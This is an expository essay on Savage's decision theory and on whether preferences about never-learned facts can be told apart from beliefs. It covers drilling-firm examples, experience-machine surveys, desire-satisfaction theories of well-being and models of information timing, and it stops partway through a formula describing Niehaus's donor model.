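# Preferences About Unobserved Facts and Their Separation from Belief in Savage's Decision Theory

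## States, outcomes and acts in Savage's framework

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices relate to her beliefs and desires. In its standard form, expected utility theory, a rational agent evaluates an option by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. She prefers the option with the highest average.

Many of the things people want are facts they will never observe. A donor wants a distant village to have clean water, and a dying parent wants her children to flourish after her death. This raises the question of whether such a preference is for the fact itself or only for the agent's belief in it. Preferences can also be hard to infer from choices, because a choice under uncertainty reflects both belief and desire, and someone who sees only the choice may be unable to tell how much each contributed.

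The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) ranks the theory of the American statistician Leonard Savage (1917–1971) as the best-known normative account of choice under uncertainty, that is, an account of how an agent's attitudes ought to cohere. Savage published his main book in 1954. Bruce Hill's entry on him, *Savage, Leonard Jimmie*, in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography (2008), compares it with earlier work. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived utilities for agents who already know the probabilities. Bruno de Finetti had a theory of subjective probability without a full theory of utility, and Frank Ramsey had derived subjective probability and utility together in 1926. Savage also derived both, more completely than Ramsey, from an agent's preferences between uncertain options.

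Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972) rests on what he called a personalistic view of probability, in which a probability measures how confident a particular person is that a particular proposition is true. Most statisticians of his day held that probabilities belong to repeatable processes such as coin tosses. On their view, it makes little sense to say that there is a 0.6 probability of water under a certain field, since the water is either there or it isn't. Savage also promised to justify the statistical methods these statisticians had developed. In a 1971 preface, he called that promise "rash and unfulfilled", though he thought the first seven chapters, which contain the theory of choice, needed no radical revision.

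### Ana's wells

Ana can fund one well, in either village A or village B. Water lies under only one of them. She does not know which, and she will never hear what happened. She is 60 per cent confident that the water is under A. She cares only that people get water, not which village they live in.

| | Water under A (belief 0.6) | Water under B (belief 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Fund a well in A | a village gets water (utility 1) | no village gets water (utility 0) |
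| Fund a well in B | no village gets water (utility 0) | a village gets water (utility 1) |

The columns are states. Savage defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". If it is also relevant to Ana's decision whether the pump will last, she faces four states. An event is a set of states. The event "water lies under A" contains the two states in which A has the water, one where the pump lasts and one where it fails. Savage's example is a box of a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten. It has 4,096 states, and twelve of them make up the event that exactly one egg is rotten. He thought that the larger description does no harm in principle and that a small one is often handier, but he admitted that he could give no general rule for choosing between them.

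States also have to be outside the agent's control. The introductory text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about a student who divides the possibilities into "will pass" and "won't pass". In her table, not studying is better in both columns because it is more fun whether or not she passes. The table leaves out the effect of studying on whether she passes. Ana's table does not have this problem, because drilling does not move groundwater.

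The cells contain outcomes, the things the agent ends up with and cares about. Savage calls them "consequences" and explains the term in two ways that do not quite agree. He first says a consequence is "anything that may happen to the person". A page later he also counts how other people fare and what God wills, and in general "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned". Ana's table contains proper outcomes only on the wider reading, because nothing happens to Ana whichever village has the water. Savage's proof works with any set of outcomes, so it gives no reason to prefer the narrower reading.

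The outcomes must include everything the agent cares about, or the decision table will misdescribe her problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two partners in crime each choose whether to confess. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight. A prisoner who cares only about his own sentence does better by confessing, whatever his partner does. If he instead wants to keep their total sentence low, the outcomes must also include his partner's sentence, and he does better by staying silent, whatever his partner does. The two tables have the same states and acts but different outcomes.

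An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. "Fund a well in A" is the function that assigns water for a village to the first state and no water to the second. Savage counts two acts that agree in every state as one act, even if they are described differently. Two states and two outcomes allow four functions: Ana's two options, one function that gives a village water in both states, and one that gives it in neither. A function that assigns the same outcome to every state is a constant act. Ana could perform both of her constant acts, by paying for two wells, if she had the money, or for none. Often, though, nobody could perform a constant act. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an act that assigns "miserable wet stroll" even to the state in which it does not rain. Savage's theory nevertheless requires the agent to have preferences over all these functions, including the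 ones nobody could perform.

Preference can be understood in two ways. For Savage, an agent prefers one act to another if, loosely speaking, she would choose it if those two were the only acts open to her. He wanted to determine preferences from decisions, not from answers to introspective questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists now take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Ana's case fits either reading, because she would send the money to A and she judges that to be the better thing to do.

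### The expected utility formula

To compare her two acts, Ana multiplies the utility in each cell by her belief in that column and adds the results along the row. Funding A comes to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and funding B comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she should fund A. The word "expected" in "expected utility" is slightly misleading, because she cannot actually get a utility of 0.6 when a village will either have water, with utility 1, or not, with utility 0.

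In general, for an act f,

$$U(f)=\sum_{s} P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Here s runs over the states, P(s) is the agent's probability for the state s, f(s) is the outcome of the act in that state, and u(f(s)) is the utility of that outcome. When there are infinitely many states, as Savage's theorem requires, an integral replaces the sum. The probabilities must add up to 1, but the zero and unit of the utility scale can be chosen freely. If Ana scored her two outcomes 15 and 5 instead of 1 and 0, her acts would have expected utilities of 11 and 9, and A's would still be higher.

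P applies to states and u to outcomes, so the formula assigns no utility to "water lies under A" by itself. It also assigns no basic probability to "a village gets water". The probability of an outcome under a given act is the total probability of the states in which the act produces it. Belief and taste therefore have different domains before Savage introduces any postulates about preferences.

### Never-learned facts

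Ana does not know where the water is when she chooses, and she will not find out afterwards. The water's location is a never-learned fact, which is a fact the agent does not know when choosing and does not discover later. In most textbook cases, the agent does find out. For example, someone who goes out without an umbrella soon learns whether it rains.

The formula contains no term for what the agent later finds out, so it handles both kinds of case in the same way. Savage remarks that his theory "makes no formal reference to time"; an event obtains or it doesn't. His examples of things a person might be uncertain about include whether a particular egg is rotten, the noon temperature at the site of Chicago on every day from the year 1 to the year 4000, and the results of an endless series of coin tosses, which no one could learn in full. Ana's 0.6 is the same whether she hears about the well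 next week or never, provided that hearing about it does not matter to her. If it does matter, her outcomes are too coarse, and "a village gets water and Ana hears of it" has to be a separate outcome.

Savage's best-known example already includes a fact that is never learned. A cook finds five good eggs in a bowl and an unbroken sixth egg beside it that may be rotten.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
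|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

In the bottom row, the cook throws the egg away without inspecting it. He eats the same omelet in either state and never learns which state he was in, but Savage still enters two different outcomes. If the cook minds wasting good food, the possible waste counts against throwing the egg away, even though he will never know whether it occurred. The example also shows that an agent's choice can determine whether he learns a fact, since cracking the egg would have shown whether it was good.

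This shows that Savage's framework can represent such preferences without any special device, but not that anyone has them or that it is reasonable to have them.

### Three senses of separation

Ana's preference for funding A over funding B depends on her beliefs, since it would reverse if the 0.6 were 0.3. If anything about her is separate from belief, it must be her preference among outcomes, which u measures. But "separate" can mean that the two have different objects, that an observer can measure each on its own, or that one can change while the other stays fixed.

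Savage's formula gives belief and desire different objects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, outcomes are the target of desire and states the target of belief, and the distinction "serves to neatly separate" the two. This separation results from how Savage set up his theory. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, by contrast, propositions are the objects of both belief and desire. The two domains in Savage's formula are therefore weak evidence about what people's desires are actually directed at. They do show that one can write down a coherent theory in which Ana values water in a village and has beliefs about something else, the ground.

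It is harder to say whether anyone could measure Ana's belief and her taste separately. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, writes that beliefs and preferences are "jointly manifested in choice behavior". Suppose that Ana does care which village gets the water, so that "A gets water" and "B gets water" are now two outcomes, and that she thinks the water equally likely to be under either village. If her utilities are 1.2 for water in A, 0.8 for water in B and 0 for no water, then funding A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and funding B has one of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. These figures are the same as for the impartial Ana who thought, based on the geology, that the water was more likely to be under A. Belief and taste have different objects in both versions, but her choice between the two wells does not reveal which version is true.

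Savage was unwilling to rest the theory on simply asking her, because he wanted probability to bear on what people do and was mainly interested in states of mind that show in more than talk. He instead considered many choices and imposed postulates on how they fit together. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that even then the derivation yields a single probability only by adopting the convention that a constant act has the same utility in every state, which no choice can test.

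Separate change, the remaining sense, means that new information alters an agent's preferences through her beliefs and leaves her tastes alone. Karni lists this among the working assumptions of any choice-based Bayesian theory, that is, any in which an agent revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Savage has a similar postulate, that knowledge of an event cannot reverse a preference among outcomes.

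The impartial Ana can illustrate this, because she can get evidence about a fact she will never learn. Before she pays, a surveyor reports signs of water at B. Ana thinks such a report had a 0.2 chance if the water is under A and a 0.7 chance if it is under B. Bayes' rule gives a new probability for A of (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3. Funding A is now worth 0.3 and funding B 0.7, so she switches to B, although her utilities have not changed.

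Tastes can also change while beliefs stay the same. Suppose Ana then grows attached to the people of A, until water there is worth 3 to her and water in B is still worth 1. Her beliefs remain at 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so funding A has an expected utility of 0.9 and funding B has 0.7, and she prefers to fund A again. Someone who knew only that she had favoured A, then B, then A again could not tell whether the second switch came from a change in her beliefs about the ground or in her feelings about the villages.

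## What a preference about an unknown fact shows

Ana wants the well she pays for to work, but she will never hear whether it does. Her preference seems to be about the water, not about anything in her own mind. An argument for this reading has three premises. Let p be the proposition that her well works.

1. Ana prefers p to not-p.
2. What she believes about the well would be the same whether p is true or false.
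3. With that belief held fixed, she still ranks the case in which p is true above the case in which it is false.
4. Therefore, what she ranks is not her belief.

If Ana cared only about her beliefs, two cases in which she believes the same thing would be equally good to her. She ranks one above the other, so she must care about something besides her beliefs. This is consistent with her also enjoying the belief that the well works.

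Premise 1 proves little by itself, because it is also true of a donor who wants her well to work only because working wells bring thank-you letters. Premise 2 rules out that donor, as long as no letter will come.

Premise 2 requires more than ignorance at the time of choice. The person's belief about the fact must also stay the same at every later time. A student who has sat an exam doesn't know whether he passed, and he hopes that he did. But he will get his results on Friday, and if he cared only about what he will believe from then on, he would have the same hope and would have studied just as hard. Most facts that people don't know are like this, so ignorance alone is weak evidence that someone cares about the fact itself. The person must also expect her belief to stay the same, because if Ana half expects the charity to write, she may be looking forward to the letter.

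The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Someone who thinks that Ana cares only about her beliefs can accept premise 2 and deny that she ranks the two cases differently. Ana would disagree, but she could be wrong about herself. Her decision to fund a well in A rather than B doesn't prove that she cares about more than her beliefs, even though she will never learn the result. If she funds A, she will be 60 per cent confident for the rest of her life that a village has water. If she funds B, she will be only 40 per cent confident. Someone who wanted only that confidence would therefore also fund A.

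### Choosing between the fact and the belief

A better test needs a choice in which the option that is better for the village is worse for Ana's later belief. Suppose that she has to pick one of two drilling firms. Firm X does good work and has a 0.8 chance of producing a working well, but because of a clerical mix-up it will send her a report that the well failed. Firm Y has only a 0.3 chance, but it sends every donor photographs of a gushing pump. Ana knows all this when she chooses. She then forgets it and believes whatever she receives. (If she remembered, she would ignore Y's photographs.)

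Let her utility be

$$U = a\cdot F + b\cdot B$$

F is 1 if the well works and 0 if it doesn't. B is 1 if she later believes it works and 0 if she believes it failed. The numbers a and b measure how much she cares about the fact and the later belief. Option X has an expected utility of 0.8a, because the bad report makes B equal to 0. Option Y has an expected utility of 0.3a + b. She therefore takes X only if 0.5a exceeds b.

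If b is positive, taking X shows that a is more than twice as large as b, and so also positive. Someone who cares only about her later belief has an a of 0 and takes Y. She would take Y under any formula, not just one that adds the two terms, provided she would rather believe in success than in failure.

The condition on b is needed because Ana might find it embarrassing to think of herself as a benefactor. In that case b would be negative, and she might take X just to get the bad report. One could check for this by offering Ana a choice between a good report and a bad one about the same well.

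She could take Y and still care about the fact. With a = 1 and b = 0.6, X is worth 0.8 and Y is worth 0.9, so she takes Y even though the water matters more to her than the belief does. If X were certain to work and Y certain to fail, X would be worth 1 and Y only 0.6, so she would take X. She takes X whenever the gap between the two probabilities, multiplied by a, exceeds b. The gap at which she is indifferent between X and Y gives the ratio of b to a, here 0.6.

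Ana might also care about being right, whatever the truth is. Let k be the weight she puts on having a true belief. Under X, she believes the well failed, and she is right with probability 0.2. Under Y, she believes it works, and she is right with probability 0.3. She now takes X only if 0.5a is greater than b + 0.1k. Caring about being right makes Y slightly more attractive, so it cannot explain why she would take X.

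### Evaluating with beliefs

A common objection is that an agent can only evaluate her picture of the world. When Ana compares the two firms, she compares an imagined village that has water with an imagined village that doesn't, so it may seem that she values the picture rather than the water itself.

Ana has only her beliefs to evaluate with, but that doesn't mean she is evaluating her beliefs. A father who takes his son's temperature has only the thermometer to go by, but he wants his son to be well, and lowering the reading by holding the thermometer under a cold tap would not satisfy him.

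*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) makes the difference precise with two ways to program an agent. The first program picks the option after which its own utility calculation will return the highest number. The second predicts what each option will lead to and applies its present utility calculation to the prediction. If an option would create a false belief that things have gone well, the first program picks it, while the second still picks whichever option it predicts will actually turn out better.

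In Ana's case, suppose that the utility calculation counts only whether the well works. The first program scores X at 0 and Y at 1, because those are the numbers it will compute after reading the reports. The second scores X at 0.8 and Y at 0.3. The first program therefore chooses Y and the second chooses X, although both work entirely from an internal picture of the world. Ana has to use such a picture too, but we can't tell from this which program she resembles.

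A version of the objection that is harder to answer appeals to how she feels while she is choosing. Perhaps she finds the thought of cheating a village out of its water unpleasant and takes X to stop the feeling. The choice between X and Y can't rule this out, because she has the feeling before she forgets. But the feeling lasts for minutes and the happy belief would last for years, so she would have to give those minutes enormous weight. It is also unclear why the thought would hurt someone who didn't care about the village. The simplest explanation is that it hurts because she does care, although this isn't a proof.

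Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only what Ana's preference is about, not that the thing exists. If the charity were a fraud and had invented both villages, Ana would still take X for the same reasons, just as a believer can want to please a god whether or not that god exists.

### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a choice with a similar structure. Rowland (2017) quotes the passage in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Neuropsychologists can connect you to a machine that gives you any experience you like, such as that of finishing a great novel or making a friend, while your body floats in a tank. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes at length, you forget having plugged in, trustworthy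 beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and everyone else can have one too, so you need not stay behind to help anybody.

Nozick expected most people to refuse. Refusing is like taking X, since both mean giving up pleasant false beliefs for the sake of how things really are. But Ana would gain only one comforting belief from firm Y, while someone who entered the machine would gain a lifetime of enjoyment and lose all contact with real people.

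His target was hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. The argument against it moves from people's refusals to the claim that reality matters to them apart from how it feels, and from there to the claim that reality is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the second step isn't deductively valid, because many people could want something that isn't good for them. Defenders of the argument instead present the claim that reality is good for people as the best explanation of what they want. Only the first step bears on whether Ana's preference is about the well.

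Some philosophers reject that stage too. According to the encyclopedia, Silverstein argued in 2000 that people who refuse the machine are still unconsciously seeking pleasure, since pleasure shapes all their desires. This has the same weakness as the appeal to Ana's discomfort. People who refuse are turning down the more pleasant life, so Silverstein has to assume they have an unconscious desire that nobody has demonstrated. The weaker claim that dread of the tank explains some refusals is more plausible.

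### What people choose in surveys

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tested several versions of the scenario. Of the 79 people given Nozick's original, only 16 per cent said they would plug in. About a third of those who refused ignored something Nozick had stipulated, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others wrote things like "I can't because I have responsibilities to others".

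Critics of Nozick say that fear of breakdowns and responsibility to others both distort people's answers, because he was asking only what would be best for the person who plugs in. A fear of breakdowns does spoil the evidence, since a hedonist would also avoid a faulty machine. But a mother who stays out of the machine for her children's sake wants something for her children and not just a pleasant experience for herself. Her answer is good evidence that people care about facts outside their own minds, even if it is useless as evidence about well-being.

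De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave it. There were three groups of 24. One group learned nothing about their real lives, the second learned that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and the third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the shares who wanted to return to reality as 54, 13 and 50 per cent. (The encyclopedia mentions only the 13 per cent and leaves out the prison, which makes the result look much more damaging to Nozick than it was.)

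De Brigard attributed the pattern to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever one already has. On his account, people refuse Nozick's machine because it would replace their present lives, so we can't infer from their refusal that they value reality. He still defends this position in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding that risk aversion may also influence them.

Status quo bias may well explain why so many students in the Monaco group stayed where they were, but it cannot explain why 54 per cent of the students who knew nothing about their real lives chose them anyway. Those students gave up everything familiar for a life whose only known attraction was that it was real. Some of them may have chosen it out of curiosity, though, and in groups of 24 the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student.

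Weijers tried to remove status quo bias from both sides. In his version, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now settle in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent said that the machine would be the best choice for Boris himself. In the workshop slides *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers later broke down the shift from responses to Nozick's scenario. Removing irrelevant details accounted for about 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and neutralising the status quo for another 12. By his figures, status quo bias produced less than a third of the shift.

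Rowland objects that Boris's two lives are not equally pleasant. Someone can value reality and still think a much happier life in the machine is better overall. In Ana's formula, this person has a positive a, but b outweighs it. Rowland therefore told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

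The encyclopedia judges this survey harshly because Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, so a convinced hedonist would have had to pick one at random. But random picks would have divided about evenly, and only one of the 73 said in the written explanation that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that people gave up nothing by choosing the real life. Even someone nearly certain that only pleasure matters should then choose it, in case she is wrong. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but almost no evidence of how much.

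In *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), Hindriks and Douven varied the technology's effect on a person's beliefs by comparing the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences. Only 29 per cent accepted the machine, while 53 per cent accepted the pill. According to the encyclopedia, the pill changes how a person feels but not how she perceives the world. We would expect this difference in acceptance if people object to losing touch with the facts, but a pill is also far less strange than a tank.

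The 2018 slides also contain two newer surveys of Americans recruited online. In one, Weijers offered each person a permanent place in a machine that would supply improved versions of their friends and family, and 42 per cent of 140 people thought they should accept. In the other, he added that their real friends and family had all entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent of 101 people thought they should accept. Weijers infers that much of what people value in reality is their existing relationships. The result doesn't show whether they value those relationships for more than the experience of having them. Life outside would also be lonelier without their friends and family, and that alone would make the machine more attractive to a hedonist.

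| Researcher | Scenario | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, really in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, really rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | 82 | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
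| Weijers | A place in a solitary machine | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 68% |

The answers vary too much with the wording for any single percentage to measure how much people value reality. According to the encyclopedia, Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions than other people were. The surveys fit the view that most people give reality some weight and that many would give it up for enough happiness. They are hard to reconcile with the view that people care only about experience, unless nearly everyone in Rowland's survey was breaking a tie.

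These surveys also differ from the question about Ana. Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for Boris, or for the respondents themselves, but people can prefer what doesn't benefit them.

### Wanting something and benefiting from it

*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) gives an example in which you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You say you are full and let your friend have it. You keep craving it all evening, but you never wish you had chosen differently. You preferred that your friend get the slice, even though you would have been better off eating it.

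This is awkward for the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Heathwood responds by distinguishing two senses of "want". A person may merely be disposed to try to bring something about, or she may find it genuinely appealing, and only the satisfaction of the second kind of desire benefits her. A working well may therefore not benefit Ana if she donates purely from duty, but it may make her life better if the thought of the village having water attracts her.

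Whether a satisfied preference can make a person's life go better without her ever knowing is a separate dispute. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit hearing of it. Parfit thought it implausible that the cure makes his life go better, and he rejected any theory that implies it does.

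Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, accepts the implication. On his theory, a desire is satisfied when what the person wants is the case, whether or not the person finds out, and the benefit equals the strength of the desire. If Ana's desire for a working well has a strength of 5, a working well improves her life by 5 and a dry one worsens it by 5, even though she never notices the difference.

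Lukas begins his case with a businessman whose family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him. The man is happy, but many people think his life is worse than it would be if the love were real. A theory that counts only what he is aware of can't explain why. Lukas argues that once unnoticed facts count for the businessman, there is no good way to stop them from counting for Parfit. Requiring that a desire be about one's own life wouldn't help, because Parfit could want to live in a world in which the stranger is cured.

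The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that a person is just a body and a mind, so nothing can benefit him without changing one or the other, and the stranger's cure changes neither. Lukas replies that well-being measures how good someone's life is, and that a life includes relations to the rest of the world. A biographer who left out whether the businessman's wife loved him would have left out part of his life. This reply works well for the businessman, but it seems less natural to call a biography of Parfit incomplete because it omits whether a stranger he once met was cured.

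Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, also considers an awareness requirement, under which a satisfied desire benefits someone only if she believes it is satisfied. Yu rejects this requirement using an example of two businessmen who have no opinion on whether anyone loves them. One is loved and the other isn't, and the first seems to have the better life even though neither believes he is loved.

Yu thinks Parfit does benefit, but less than one would expect, because people who want something usually also want to know whether they got it. If the desire for the cure has a strength of 5 and the desire to know has a strength of 3, the cure satisfies the first and leaves the second frustrated, for a net gain of 2, which is small enough to be easily mistaken for none. Yu admits that this explanation fails when the desire to know is much weaker than the desire for the fact, as it may be for someone who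 wants people to flourish centuries from now. If Ana, for example, would give a month's wages for the well and nothing for a report on it, Yu's theory implies that a working well benefits her a great deal, which is the result Parfit found implausible.

These philosophers all accept that Parfit wants the stranger to be cured, and disagree only about whether the cure is good for Parfit. Even a theory on which people benefit merely from believing that they have what they want must distinguish the thing wanted from the belief, because otherwise the belief could not be right or wrong. Ana could therefore agree with Parfit, conclude that a working well would not benefit her, and still take X.

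## When beliefs themselves are among the outcomes

A donor who picks the worse drilling firm because of its photographs still gets something she wants, the belief that her well works. Savage's theory can represent her preferences on his wider reading of outcomes, which treats "the well works and Ana thinks it failed" as an outcome like any other.

Suppose Ana has paid for a well in A. She assigns a utility of 1 to the well working and a further 0.6 to later believing that it works.

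| | Ana believes it works | Ana believes it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The well works | 1.6 | 1 |
| The well fails | 0.6 | 0 |

The expected utility formula applies to these numbers as before, but each state must now specify what letter the charity sends as well as where the water is. Paying for a well and hearing nothing used to be the same act as paying for it and getting a report, since both put the same water in the same village in every state. They are now different acts, so nobody can predict Ana's choice without knowing how the news will reach her.

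Beliefs also come in degrees, which creates a further problem. If no letter comes, Ana will stay 60 per cent confident whether or not there is water under A. Her outcome in each state then includes the figure 0.6, which is her probability for one of those states. P still applies to states and u to outcomes, but a probability has become part of an outcome. Dillenberger notes a related problem. The standard theory of risk ranks probability distributions over final outcomes, so it cannot represent people whose willingness to take a risk depends on how they watch it resolve.

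### Free information

An agent who gets no utility from her beliefs never pays to avoid free information. The example of the surveyor who looked for signs of water at B shows why. Without his report, Ana funds A and has a 0.6 chance of success. There is a 0.4 chance that he reports signs of water, in which case she funds B and has a 0.7 chance of success. Otherwise, her confidence in A rises to 0.8 and she funds A. The survey therefore raises her overall chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76.

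In general, for a signal s and the available acts f,

$$E\left[\max_f E[u(f)\mid s]\right]\ \ge\ \max_f E[u(f)]$$

The left side is the expected utility she can get if she sees the signal before choosing, and the right side is what she can get if she doesn't. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always ignore the signal and do what she would have done without it. I. J. Good published this result in 1967. If the news comes too late to affect any choice, the two sides are equal, so this agent wouldn't pay to get or to avoid a letter about a finished well.

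Now let Ana's utility be aF + g(q), where F is 1 if the well works and 0 otherwise, q is her later confidence that it works, and g(q) is how much she enjoys that confidence. With no letter, q stays at 0.6. An honest letter would raise q to 1 with probability 0.6 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.4, so its average would also be 0.6. If g is a straight line, she is still indifferent to the letter, even though she gets utility from belief.

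If g(q) = √q, her enjoyment is about 0.77 without the letter and averages 0.6 with it, so she would pay to avoid it. If g(q) = q², the figures are 0.36 and 0.6, and she would pay to receive it. The other part of her utility, aF, has an expected value of 0.6a in every case, because the letter doesn't affect the water. Her attitude to the letter therefore reveals something about g but nothing about a, so a donor who throws it away unopened may still care a great deal about the village.

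People can also avoid information for reasons that have nothing to do with enjoying their beliefs. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, points out that Good's result assumes the agent is certain she will respond to the evidence rationally. Neth prefers to grade papers without seeing the names, since knowing that George got an A last time might influence this grade more than it should. A teacher who grades this way cares about the grade's accuracy and distrusts her own later judgement.

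### When the news arrives

Often the news is sure to come and people care about when. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for an agent who distinguishes between lotteries according to when their uncertainty resolves. They showed that no single utility function over payoffs can represent her choices. In a common version of their theory, the value of her prospects at time t is

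$$V_t=u(c_t)+\beta\,\varphi^{-1}\left(E[\varphi(V_{t+1})]\right)$$

Here c is what she consumes, β discounts the future, and φ is an increasing function with inverse φ⁻¹. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility with discounting, and timing doesn't matter.

Suppose someone has φ(x) = √x and does not discount the future. She will have meals worth 9 tomorrow. The day after, she will have a feast worth 16 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the coin is tossed today, her prospects tomorrow will be worth either 25 or 9. The square roots, 5 and 3, average 4, which gives a value of 16 when squared. If the coin is tossed just before the feast, the square roots of 16 and 0 average 2, so the gamble is worth 4. Adding tomorrow's 9 gives a total of 13. She would therefore give up as much as 3 units of utility today to have the coin tossed early. With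 φ(x) = x², she would prefer the late toss.

She can't use the early news to plan her spending, because the coin determines what she eats rather than her income. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) makes this point about gambles of this kind. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) say the theory builds in a "pure psychic preference" for early or late resolution. But the formula contains no term for relief or suspense, and other explanations fit the same choices.

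One such explanation is that she acts on the news in a way the observer can't see. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, consider a worker who may be promoted in several years and can neither save nor borrow. She might still want to know now whether she will be, so that she can prepare mentally or buy durable goods that suit her future income. They prove that, under their axioms, any preference for early resolution can be represented as if the agent took such a hidden action. Another explanation, from the 2023 work on recursive preferences, is that she distrusts her own probabilities. Under mild assumptions about risk aversion, she behaves as if she evaluated the future using a pessimistic distribution, with a penalty for departing too far from her actual estimate. A preference for early news is therefore weak evidence that she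 gets utility from her beliefs themselves.

Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, object to the Kreps–Porteus theory itself. They think timing should matter less as one outcome approaches certainty. If the utility of a lottery resolved at time τ is the average of u(x, τ) over its outcomes x, then that utility approaches u(x, τ) as the probability of x approaches 1. Timing therefore stops mattering in the limit only if u(x, τ) is the same for every τ, and in that case it can't matter for any lottery.

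The argument is valid, but the recursive formula doesn't have this form, because it converts the late gamble back through φ⁻¹ before adding tomorrow's meals. If the chance of heads in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the advantage of the early toss shrinks from 3 to about 0.12, as Pope and Selten think it should.

### Hope and dread

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy put the feelings into the model explicitly in 2001. As Pope and Selten describe a simplified version, there are two periods, and utility depends only on the person's emotional state in each:

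$$U=E[u_1(e_1)+u_2(e_2)],\qquad e_1=g_1(x_1,L),\qquad e_2=g_2(x_2)$$

The agent's physical circumstances in the two periods are x₁ and x₂, and her emotional states are e₁ and e₂. How she feels in the first period depends on L, the probability distribution she then assigns to her second-period emotional state.

Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease, is a natural application. A woman whose parent had it has an even chance of carrying the gene, and a test would show whether she does. Suppose her later life is worth 10 to her if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill. The time before that is worth 6 if she knows she will be healthy, 0 if she knows she will be ill, and 4 if she is in doubt. Without the test, her expected utility is 4 + 5 = 9. With it, the first period averages 3, for a total of 8, so she declines the test. She would take it if the result let her plan her life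 better and that were worth 2 to her, or if doubt made her so miserable that the first period was worth only 1 without the test.

A person may pay for something mostly because of the hope it gives them. Pope and Selten give the example of a $2 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million. Its expected payout is only $1, but the buyer may enjoy imagining the win and want the draw to be as late as possible.

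Adding the two periods together assumes that the agent cares only about the probabilities of each period's feelings taken separately, which Pope and Selten consider far from obvious. Suppose a patient compares two prospects. The first gives her an even chance of being hopeful and then recovering, or gloomy and then dying. The second gives her an even chance of being hopeful and then dying, or gloomy and then recovering. The formula ranks the two equally because each gives her a one-half chance of hope and a one-half chance of recovery, but a patient who hates having her hopes dashed would prefer the first.

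The model also can't represent Ana's concern for the village. It counts only her feelings in the two periods, and the well's success can't affect those because she will never learn whether it works. Pope and Selten remark that theories of choice over time generally assume that people learn of each period's events as they happen. Such theories deal with when a person learns something, so they don't cover facts that the person never learns.

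### Donors who value their impression of the result

The economist Paul Niehaus built a model for exactly these facts. Niehaus (2020), in *A theory of good intentions*, assumes that a donor cares about how things turn out for the beneficiary as he perceives them. His payoff is

$$u(d)+E_{\hat\pi}[v(d,\theta)]$$

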